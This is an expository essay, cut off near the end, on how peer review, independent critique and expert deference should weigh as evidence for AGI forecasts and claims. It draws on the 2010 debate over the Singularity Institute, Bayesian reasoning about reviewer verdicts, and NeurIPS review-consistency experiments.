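# Peer review and independent critique as evidence for or against predictions about artificial general intelligence

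## What AGI groups claim and why outsiders ask for independent scrutiny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, so a forecaster who has office work in mind can give an earlier date than one who also requires original science, even if they don't disagree. Organisations that study AGI or try to build it (AGI groups) make public claims about when it will come and what it will do. Few readers can check these claims, so many treat the verdicts of outsiders who have checked them as evidence. These outsiders include journal referees, reviewers hired by a funder, independent testers and other critics. The strength of this evidence depends on who judged, how they judged and, above all, which claim they judged.

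An early call for independent scrutiny came in 2010, when a donor asked in a long web forum post whether he should believe the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit founded in 2000. SIAI held that superhuman AI was likely, that it would by default be disastrous for humanity, and that research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for people, deserved donors' money ahead of most other causes. The donor found the reasoning coherent but could not tell whether anything beyond the argument itself supported it. He complained that people were giving considerable sums even though no third party had examined the reasoning and there was no peer review. He also wondered why better-known figures, including the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, did not act as if the danger were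 real.

More than 600 comments followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's co-founder and chief theorist, impatiently asked whether the critic had read the essays that set out the reasoning. Supporters argued more mildly that SIAI's programme was the conclusion of a long public argument, so a critic would be useful if he found a particular gap in it, but not if he merely demanded justification. It is reasonable to require that of a referee but not of a donor, since the essays ran to hundreds of posts. Other participants objected that an organisation asking the public for money ought to state its case at more than one level of detail. Yudkowsky apologised once he learned that the critic had himself given money.

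A better reply was that direct evidence is unavailable, because nobody can run the experiment in which a hostile superintelligence gets loose. Yudkowsky wrote that SIAI's conclusions were extrapolations, in several steps, from generalisations that the evidence did support, and that it made no sense to wait for direct confirmation. Others added that a donor does not need certainty, because even a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can justify a gift. That is true, but the reader still has to estimate the chance, and long arguments are fragile. One participant asked whether each step was certain enough to make the whole argument nearly certain. (Seven independent steps at 90% each leave about 48% for the whole.) Yudkowsky denied that the case was a long chain, saying that the positive arguments were short and the length came from rebutting objections. He may be right, but a reader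 would want a second opinion on how many doubtful premises the argument has.

One commenter did offer evidence from outside SIAI. He cited a chess program rated some 400 points above Garry Kasparov's peak and an electronic circuit, produced by simulated evolution, that worked although its design made no sense to engineers. The donor said this came closer than any other reply to what he had asked for, but he still doubted that it established the conclusion. His doubt was reasonable to some extent, because a machine that beats everyone at chess shows that human ability is not the limit in chess, but doesn't show that an AI could improve itself without limit.

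The donor's appeal to silent authorities was weaker. Vinge had written that human extinction was one possible outcome. According to Carl Shulman, a researcher close to SIAI, Hanson put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind between 1% and 50%, and expected to narrow that range if he thought about it longer. The donor had also named the novelist Charles Stross, and a supporter asked whether there was any reason to think that Stross had ever considered SIAI's claims. Silence from someone who has not looked at a question is hardly evidence. Shulman also said that the philosopher David Chalmers had begun to write about superhuman AI and took the danger seriously, but would probably have stayed quiet for quite some time if he had not been invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference that SIAI helped to run. Silence can therefore hide agreement, and the experts a group can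 cite are often people it sought out.

The complaint that nobody had examined SIAI was somewhat overstated. Critics had been at work for years, and some had already argued about who was entitled to judge. In May 2003 Samantha (2003), replying on a mailing list under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", scorned the idea that authority over such matters should lie with the general public. *SIAI CV critique*, an undated page on a University of Wisconsin site, went point by point through SIAI's proposal that a mature superintelligence could work out what humanity would collectively want and adopt that as its values. It objected that the proposal left out the values that would drive the system while it was still developing. According to the critique, SIAI answered that the system need not be a mind at all, only a very powerful optimisation process. The critique replied that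 human brains and natural selection both depend heavily on reinforcement, and that an intelligence without it would at best be much less efficient. This objection was specific and answerable, but the donor of 2010 still lacked a judge whom both sides accepted and any procedure that obliged SIAI to respond.

### The layperson's position

A reader in the donor's place cannot assess the argument, nor can he directly assess the people who offer to assess it for him. For example, Yudkowsky had treated one interpretation of quantum mechanics as obviously correct and as a test of clear thinking. A sympathetic participant answered that he would not take a non-physicist's word for it, however persuasive, because he knew too little physics to notice if the claims were made up.

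Turning to experts raises the same problem again. Shulman cited a survey taken at a conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median respondent put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, and of extinction through AI at 5%. Another participant objected that people who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually worried. Shulman answered that most of them specialized in asteroids, nuclear weapons and other dangers, not AI. Both points are sound, and they make the figures harder to use, because the respondents were self-selected for concern and few of them were experts on AI.

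The donor also wrote to experts. The first reply he published likened SIAI to a cult and claimed that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program, which another participant promptly showed to be false. The letter contained no sign that its author had worked through any of the arguments. A layperson can notice this without technical knowledge, and can often also find out who chose the expert and what question the expert was answering.

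### Who makes the claims

SIAI took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It spent years studying the mathematics of AI systems with dependable goals and later turned mostly to warning the public. The non-profit AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of AI development, and its best known is the scenario *AI 2027*. Another non-profit, METR, measures what AI models can do. Large laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems, sell access to them, and publish test results, safety assessments and predictions about their own products.

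These groups make very different sorts of claim, often in the same document. Five are worth keeping apart.

A formal result is a theorem. One of SIAI's early aims was to prove that a program could keep its goals while rewriting itself. A competent mathematician can check such a proof line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on the author's reputation. But the proof is limited by its definitions. A participant in the 2010 discussion remarked that one might prove that a program meets a written specification of "Friendly", but nobody can prove that the specification is what people want.

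METR's best-known figures measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A second team can try to reproduce a figure by running the same model on the same tasks. It can also ask whether the tasks resemble real work, a harder question that reproducing the figure doesn't answer.

AGI groups also make arguments, in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from premises the reader already has reason to accept. SIAI's central argument was roughly that most possible artificial minds would not share human goals, and that the intuitive ways of building one that does all fail, so an AI built without special care will probably be dangerous. Re-running an experiment cannot settle this, so a critic has to attack a premise or a step. In 2010 one critic pointed out that programmers do not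 pick programs at random, so we can infer little about the minds people will build from what most possible minds are like. The reply was that until somebody knows which designs are safe, developers' good intentions narrow the range of likely designs much less than they suppose. This is a substantive disagreement about how far engineers can steer a system they do not fully understand, and a referee could clarify it but not resolve it.

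Forecasts attach a date or a probability to an event. According to Shulman, Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 was somewhat more likely than not. Readers can eventually check a forecast like that against events, but a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability near one half was accurate. They would need many forecasts from the same person to judge whether the probabilities are reliable. Conditional forecasts are harder to check. The researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whom another participant cited, expected the technology for emulating a whole human brain around 2030 to 2050, provided that funding was sufficient and computing power kept growing. If the technology doesn't arrive by then, their defenders can say that funding was insufficient.

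The last kind of claim is that a group is competent to act on its own forecast, and so deserves money, influence or trust. People can accept all the other claims and still reject this one. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* supports preventing human extinction but argues that donations to SIAI did harm on balance, because Yudkowsky's statements struck many listeners as a bid for status and put them off the cause. In August 2010, a reader of the blog of GiveWell (2010), an organisation that evaluates charities, raised a similar worry. Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity that set out to reduce the risk of extinction ended up causing it. Another reader, Paul Crowley, answered that donors need not be confident of success and need only believe that their gift lowers the risk on average. That belief is what the critics dispute, and the expected-value argument can justify a gift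 with a tiny effect but not one that raises the risk.

Claims about competence also go out of date faster than the others, because organisations change. A blogger who criticised SIAI in 2010 added a note to his post in February 2014 saying that the institute had changed so much that his criticisms no longer applied.

Scrutiny of one kind of claim does not automatically carry over to another. A correct theorem about self-modifying programs does not show when AGI will arrive, and an accurate time horizon for today's models does not establish that the trend will continue. The same is true of refutations. In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, one of SIAI's defenders, argued that the work on safe goals would be necessary even if AGI were a thousand years off. Refuting SIAI's timeline would not have refuted that argument, though it would have weakened the case for donating that year. Careless errors in a group's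 proofs do give readers a reason to suspect its forecasts, where carelessness is harder to see, but the inference is weak. Inferring from sound proofs that a group forecasts well or is well run is weaker still, because skill at mathematics is different from judgement about the future or the ability to run an institute.

### The forms of scrutiny

In peer review, a journal or conference chooses referees to assess a manuscript, then accepts or rejects it. At least one SIAI supporter in 2010 hoped that papers then in preparation would bring the institute this kind of examination. In a commissioned review, a funder or the group itself asks experts, named or anonymous, to write an assessment, as one funder did in 2016 for a set of MIRI's papers. An unsolicited critique is public criticism that nobody requested. The 2010 post was one, and *AI 2027* later drew several that were far more technical.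 In independent testing, an outside team checks a measurement by repeating the test or running its own and comparing the results. A track record is the scored results of past predictions, and readers can ask for one from critics and expert judges as well as from the groups they judge.

All of these work best when carried out by an unaffiliated expert, someone with relevant knowledge who does not depend on the group for employment, funding or anything else. Such people are scarce in a field this small. The people who know a group's work well enough to judge it have often worked with its members, and experts without such ties have often not read it.

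## How much a reviewer's verdict should change belief

One reviewer's verdict will seldom settle whether a claim is sound, but it can move a reader's belief by some amount. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, gives that amount, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that the claim is sound against four that it is not. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

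posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the review, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if the claim is sound, divided by its probability if the claim is unsound. (To derive the formula, write Bayes' rule once for "sound" and once for "unsound" and divide one by the other. The overall probability of the verdict appears in both and cancels.)

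Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being sound, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of reviewing it favourably if it is sound and a 30% chance if it is not. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. Equivalently, of 100 such claims, the reviewer would favour 12 of the 20 sound ones and 24 of the 80 unsound ones, so a third of the favourably reviewed claims would be sound.

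Suppose 20 of 100 claims are sound, and a reviewer praises 60% of claims whether they are sound or not. He praises 12 sound claims and 48 unsound ones, so 20% of the claims he praises are sound, the same share as before the review. A reader learns nothing from his praise, however eminent he is. Readers need to know how often a reviewer approves of bad work, but reviews almost never include that number.

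A supporter who lets a reviewer's praise raise his confidence must also let the same reviewer's criticism lower it. The reviewer with the 60% and 30% rates writes unfavourably about 8 sound claims and 56 unsound ones, so an unfavourable review should lower the reader's belief from 20% to 12.5%. Before the review arrives, there is a 36% chance that belief will rise to 33% and a 64% chance that it will fall to 12.5%, which averages out at 20%. Someone who already knows what a reviewer will write therefore has little to learn from reading the review, which is why MIRI's advance predictions of its 2016 reviews are of some interest.

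A likelihood ratio of 2 is weak evidence. Raising a reader's confidence in a claim from 20% to 90% takes a ratio of 36, so a reviewer who praised every sound claim could praise no more than about 3% of the unsound ones. A careful referee of a mathematical proof might be that reliable, but probably no one is when judging arguments about the future of AI.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim. A referee's report that a theorem is correct is strong evidence for the theorem, but its likelihood ratio for the group's AGI timeline is close to 1, because the referee would be about as likely to write it whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred.

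### Reviewers who think alike

If several reviewers judge independently, the reader multiplies their ratios. Eight favourable reviews with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 256 and raise a 20% belief to over 98%. That figure would be too high if the eight reviewers had trained in the same departments and read the same papers, because their judgements are then unlikely to be fully independent.

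A standard approximation replaces the number of reviewers, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers. The formula comes from the variance of an average of n judgements. If each judgement has error variance s², their sum has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because each pair of reviewers shares some error. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) fully independent reviewers. Eight reviewers at r = 0.5 therefore count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8. The table applies this to eight favourable reviews with a ratio of 2 each and a prior of 20%.

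| Correlation of errors (r) | Effective number of reviewers | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief after eight favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 256 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 10 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Adding reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. If the correlation between reviewers is r, they are never worth more than 1/r independent reviewers, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand count for no more than two.

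The approximation assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate and that the correlation between their errors, r, is the same for every pair. It is exact for numerical scores if the errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for sound and unsound claims. For verdicts of "good" or "bad" it is only a rule of thumb. The correlation between verdicts can't be used as r, since competent reviewers will often agree because they are right. Nobody knows r for the people who review AGI claims. Where reviewers often disagree, r is probably lower, but each verdict is also noisier.

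The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explained when an extra opinion adds no evidence. Suppose X believes a hypothesis and Y then agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to follow X when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees in both cases, so his agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who agrees 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement can be evidence if he reaches the conclusion independently, for example through a separate experiment, or if he starts from X's reasons, looks for objections X never considered, and agrees only after answering them.

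Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is hard to fault when the condition holds, but real followers may not meet it. If a student would have left a teacher who talked nonsense, he has exercised some judgement, so his loyalty is weak evidence in the teacher's favour. The condition is still a good test to apply to a group of supporters or critics. Many of those who defended SIAI in 2010 had probably learned its case from the same essays, so the donor could learn little from the number of defenders unless some of them had tried to refute the argument.

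### What silence is worth

The arithmetic shows that a lack of outside examination is weaker evidence than either critics or supporters of a group would like. The 2010 donor counted it against SIAI, while supporters of a group sometimes count it in the group's favor because nobody has refuted the argument.

Suppose an unsound claim has a 10% chance of drawing a competent published refutation and a sound claim has none. The probability of seeing no such refutation is then 1 if the claim is sound and 0.9 if it is unsound, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Seeing none should therefore raise a 20% belief in the claim to only about 22%. The 10% figure is not especially pessimistic, since it follows from a 40% chance that a competent person reads the argument closely, a 50% chance that this reader finds the flaw, and a 50% chance that they then publish it. When hundreds of specialists are trying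 to break a celebrated proof, the chance of a refutation if the proof is unsound may be closer to 90%. The ratio is then 10, and the absence of a refutation raises a 20% belief to 71%.

A refutation is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If 10% of unsound claims draw a refutation that looks competent, and 1% of sound claims draw one that looks equally competent but is mistaken, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 against the claim.

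How much a missing refereed paper should lower belief depends on whether the group submitted one. Suppose referees accept half of the sound arguments sent to them and a fifth of the unsound ones. If a group submitted its argument and no paper appeared, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and a 20% belief should drop to 13.5%. If the group never submits to journals, whether or not its arguments are sound, the missing paper is no evidence. But if groups with sound arguments submit them 60% of the time and groups with unsound ones 40% of the time, not submitting has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, which lowers belief about as much as a rejection. So the reason a group didn't submit matters. In 2010 SIAI's supporters were still pointing to papers in preparation, so the donor could not treat the lack of refereed papers as a series of rejections.

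Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) studied a related inference from physics in *The No Alternatives Argument*. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test because, after long effort, nobody has found another that meets the same requirements. Dawid and his co-authors proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, this failure raises the probability that the theory fits all observations, past and future. The two assumptions they call most important are that the difficulty of the problem is unrelated to the number of possible alternatives, and that the failure bears on the theory only through what it indicates about that number. They also assume that having more alternatives makes it no harder to find one and no more likely that scientists have already found the right theory. Finally, the reader must not be certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

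When critics publish no refutation of an argument, the argument is more likely to be sound, but it is also more likely that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and the second probability may rise more. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 20% chance of being sound and thinks any flaws would be equally likely to be easy or hard to find. Critics would publish an easy flaw half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. If they publish none, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 20% to 25%, while the chance that flaws would be hard to find rises from 50% to 62%.

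The idea of a fast take-off, meaning a very rapid passage from modest AI to overwhelmingly capable AI, seems to have drawn little criticism at first mostly because few people had examined it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that very high confidence in the idea was unreasonable in the early and middle 2000s, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. Writers later published arguments for a slow take-off, and a number of people became much more sympathetic to that view.

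### Goldman's five sources

The reader's knowledge of the reviewers limits how accurate the likelihood ratios can be. Goldman asks how a novice could get this knowledge when two supposed experts disagree. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with his own, but a novice has no views on the subject that he trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use instead.

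The novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. The novice will also struggle to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. He can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves the main objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor indicator of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Anyone can also check some statements in a technical dispute, such as the false claim in 2010 that Yudkowsky had never written a program.

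The second source is the number of other experts on each side, which counts for less when their opinions depend on one another. A small group whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. The third is other experts' appraisals of the two rivals' competence, including degrees and professional posts. These appraisals also come from inside the field, so they help little if the whole field shares a mistake.

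American courts also rely on other experts' opinions to assess an expert's scientific testimony. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test was whether the principle behind the testimony had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court recommended four criteria, none necessary or sufficient, including whether the evidence has been peer-reviewed and published. Goldman notes that whether a jury may hear an expert is a different question from how much the jury should believe him. Readers who ask only whether a group's paper is peer-reviewed tend to confuse the two questions.

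Interests and biases are the fourth source, and often the easiest to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to see. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates its results to outsiders to win funds.

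Goldman thinks that the fifth source, past track records, may be the best. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers can still judge some old ones, because anyone can later check some statements that once took expertise to assess. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things very probably knows something that the novice does not, especially if there were so many possible answers that guessing would rarely succeed. The novice can then give some trust to the people this expert trained or vouches for.

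Track records are more useful for judging some claims about AGI than others. Anyone can check forecasts about benchmarks or chess programs within a few years. The claim that a superintelligent machine would be disastrous by default has no comparable record, and if it is true, people may not survive to check it. Readers can only ask whether people who were right about nearer-term questions are likely to be right about this one too. That inference is weaker than expecting the next eclipse prediction to be right because past ones were.

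### When to defer and when to follow the argument

Goldman's novice cannot evaluate the question himself, so he judges the experts instead. Many people who follow the AGI debate would place themselves between novice and expert, since they have read the arguments and have opinions about them. People have long disagreed about whether such opinions should count against experts' verdicts.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, held that a good enough argument makes its author's standing almost irrelevant. He imagined a famous geologist and a juvenile delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener would reasonably believe only the geologist. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist's advantage nearly vanishes. Yudkowsky's explanation is that true claims tend to have good arguments,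 and experts form their beliefs from those arguments. The expert's belief is therefore only a sign of the argument's quality, and a listener who already knows exactly how good the argument is learns nothing more from it.

He compared this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a 9% chance. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give it a 90% chance, whether or not they also know that it is night. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

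Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on conditions that he partly states himself. The listener must be able to follow the technical case, since otherwise the argument only sounds impressive. The argument must also contain everything that bears on the question. Yudkowsky allows that a leading authority's word still carries a little weight, because the authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and because some steps rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. An algebraic error comes close to meeting both conditions. Yudkowsky found a small one in a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose authority on probability he ranked far above his own, and Jaynes's standing had no bearing on whether it was an error.

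A layperson can observe only how good an argument seems to him, not how good it is. Suppose a novice finds 80% of good technical arguments convincing and 70% of flawed ones. If he starts at even odds that an argument is good, finding it convincing should raise his confidence only to 53%. If an expert who rejects 20% of good arguments and 80% of flawed ones then rejects this one, the novice's confidence should fall to 22%. A reader who can check the steps, and who is convinced by 99% of good arguments and 1% of flawed ones, should fall only from 99% to 96%, because the expert's verdict adds little to what he has already checked. So when a group tells a donor to read the essays and judge for himself, the advice is sound if he is competent to judge them. Otherwise, he would be relying on an impression that bad arguments produce nearly as often as good ones.

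*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) went much further in favour of deference. Gregory Lewis argued that in virtually all cases people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally competent person. In his central example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and know all the same considerations, but Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and would do better over many such cases than by siding with either. Adam and Beatrice can reason as the outsider does, so they should say 60% too. If Adam then adjusts the figure towards his own reading of the evidence, he counts that evidence twice.

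Lewis added that the average of many judgements is usually more accurate than a single one, and that its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, so a hundred judges have a tenth of the error of one. This assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the average of a hundred judges is about as accurate as that of two independent judges, and its error is only about 30% lower than a single judge's.

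Averaging can also discard evidence. In an example that Lewis credits to Hal Finney, two people each see a different one of two tossed coins. Both coins are heads, and each person reports a 50% chance that both are. The average is 50%, but the right answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero. Similarly, two reviewers who have examined different parts of a case can together justify more confidence than either expressed.

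Lewis is most persuasive on the excuses people make for ignoring experts. It is easy to show that a profession is biased or has a poor record, but the critic must still answer "How are you better?" An amateur may have the same biases and less knowledge. If he thinks he has an argument that the experts have missed, he can show it to them and see how many change their minds. An AGI group that believes the experts simply haven't considered its argument is predicting how they will react once they do, so it has a reason to seek review.

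Yudkowsky attacked modesty of this kind in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He objected that it asks people to ignore what they know about themselves, such as whether they have studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them. He also pointed out that most people believe in God, so a consistent averager would have to move a long way towards belief, and anyone who refuses is deciding for himself when the majority is wrong. Yudkowsky did defer in some cases. Anna Salamon, a colleague, heard his reasons for a teaching plan and still opposed it. The plan failed, and he became reluctant to disagree with her. In the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he rejects both modesty and immodesty as rules of thumb, because even a person with a real fault to correct is likely to overcorrect.

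The objection about God is a good one, as Lewis's own treatment of it shows. He puts the probability of theism at about 10%, after discounting popular belief because believers influence one another, discounting philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field, and giving extra weight to the well informed. Each step is reasonable, but each relies on his own judgement about whose opinion counts. Lewis concedes that it can be hard to decide who the relevant experts are. Around 1940, experts on explosives would probably have ruled out a bomb vastly more powerful than any that existed, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have expected one, and choosing between the two groups required some understanding of the physics. The choice is just as hard for AGI, where machine-learning researchers, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters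 could all claim to be the relevant experts.

Yudkowsky faces this difficulty too, because people who reason badly will also judge their own reasoning to be good. He replied that no rule can stop a crank from misusing it, which is true but doesn't help readers who wonder whether they are cranks themselves. Both men also appeal to results, but neither offered scored predictions, so their evidence amounts to impressions. Yudkowsky said he had not seen advocates of modesty outperform others. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus and judged that their bold claims succeeded more often than chance but still failed more often than not.

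Deference also makes reviews less useful to other people. If each reviewer adjusts his verdict towards the others' before announcing it, the later verdicts contain less new information, and a reader who counts them all counts the early ones several times. A commenter on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* reported an unpublished simulation in which people guessed a cow's weight one after another, and the crowd approached the true weight more slowly the more each person deferred to the average so far. Lewis himself recommends keeping two estimates, one based on one's own view of the evidence and one adjusted for other people's views, and usually publishing only the first. Reviewers could do the same by writing their assessments before they see anyone else's.

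Lewis suggests a compromise for readers who can follow an argument but can't judge its technical steps. They work out for themselves which premises the conclusion rests on, and defer to the relevant experts on how probable each premise is. His example is early opinion about space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a rocket would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it, so the astronomers' doubts about space travel deserved little weight. The donor of 2010 could have treated SIAI's case this way, by asking computer scientists how well programmers can control the goals of systems they don't fully understand. He would also have needed an expert on whether a machine could improve itself without limit, and it is not obvious who that would have been.

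## Refereed journals and conferences

Readers who want outside scrutiny of an AGI group usually ask first for peer review. Researchers have tested peer review more thoroughly than most other forms of scrutiny, by giving the same papers to two committees and by planting errors for referees to find. The results suggest how much weight to give a refereed paper, or the lack of one.

### From submission to publication

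An author sends a manuscript to a journal or conference, where an editor reads it first and may reject it without asking anyone else. Richard Smith, who edited the *British Medical Journal* for 13 years, wrote in *Peer review* (2006) that it rejected 60% of papers this way. The editor sends the rest to referees, usually two or three researchers who work on related subjects and review unpaid. They write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. A journal may ask for several rounds of revision before publishing. Conferences, where much machine-learning research appears, have a fixed date and usually allow one round.

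The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest refereed conferences. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how they ran it in 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Authors submitted 9,122 papers by 28 May, with their names removed. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply, and the referees then discussed the paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher who had helped choose the referees, recommended a decision, and authors heard the result on 28 September.

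On the review form, referees were asked to summarise the paper, assess its originality, quality, clarity and significance, score it from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only referees who chose 5 for confidence declared that they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Level 3, "fairly confident", was defined as not having done so.

Referees normally don't rerun an author's code or collect the data again. Smith wrote that it is "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references. The BMJ reserved the right to ask authors for raw data, but did so only once or twice and found the checking difficult, expensive and slow. The NeurIPS form also had no question about whether a paper's predictions would come true. A referee can say whether a forecast follows from the method and data the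 author describes, but has no special way of knowing what will happen.

### How often two committees agree

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their referees at random into two committees and had both judge the same 170 papers, about a tenth of all submissions. Neither committee saw the other's reviews. For the 166 papers that completed the process, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report these decisions:

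| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%.

The table also shows how well one verdict predicts another. The first committee accepted 43 papers, and the second accepted 22 of these, or 51%. Of the 123 papers that the first committee rejected, the second accepted 22, or 18%. So a paper accepted by one committee has only about an even chance with another, though that is well above the 27% of papers that the second committee accepted overall. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true figure for accepted papers could be from about 38% to a little over 60%.

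Beygelzimer and her co-chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. (This counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without these the figure is 27%.) The other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted, almost exactly as in 2014, so growth alone had not made the process noticeably noisier. But the committees hardly agreed about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A reader should therefore give a paper little extra weight because a conference singled it out.

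The chairs asked the senior members of both committees about the papers they had split on. In 48% of the replies, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Only 7% of the replies conceded that the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the chairs considered a fatal flaw.

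Much of the disagreement between referees comes from personal opinion. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that divides each referee's score into the quality that all the paper's referees see, the referee's general leniency, and the referee's private opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and private opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was private opinion. The scores of any two referees should then have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50.

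Averaging three referees' scores cancels part of their private opinions, so on these figures the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The measured correlation was only 0.55. Perhaps referees who discuss a paper pull one another's scores together, and the model's estimate of the quality they all saw wrongly includes this influence. If so, three referees on one committee may provide little more information about a paper's quality than one.

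None of these figures shows whether the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would still be arbitrary. Two committees can also disagree about whether a result is interesting while both believe it is correct. A survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, described in Communications of the ACM, suggests that merit itself is hard to determine. When co-authors ranked their joint papers by scientific contribution, they disagreed about a third of the time. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance, but the conference accepted 25.8%. An AGI group's confidence that its paper will pass peer review is therefore weak evidence that it will.

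Cortes and Lawrence later used citations as an outside measure of whether the 2014 decisions had been good. After seven years, the review scores of the 414 accepted papers had no detectable correlation with their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable (0.22), and the most cited paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the referees had been better at recognising poor papers than good ones.

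That conclusion is plausible, but these correlations don't fully establish it. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores vary little. Citations are also a poor measure of truth, especially for forecasts, since a bad forecast about AGI can collect hundreds of citations from people who think it is wrong.

### Whether referees find errors

Editors of medical journals have tested referees more directly by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the referees report. In a trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking them to sign their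 reports made a significant difference to the number they found.

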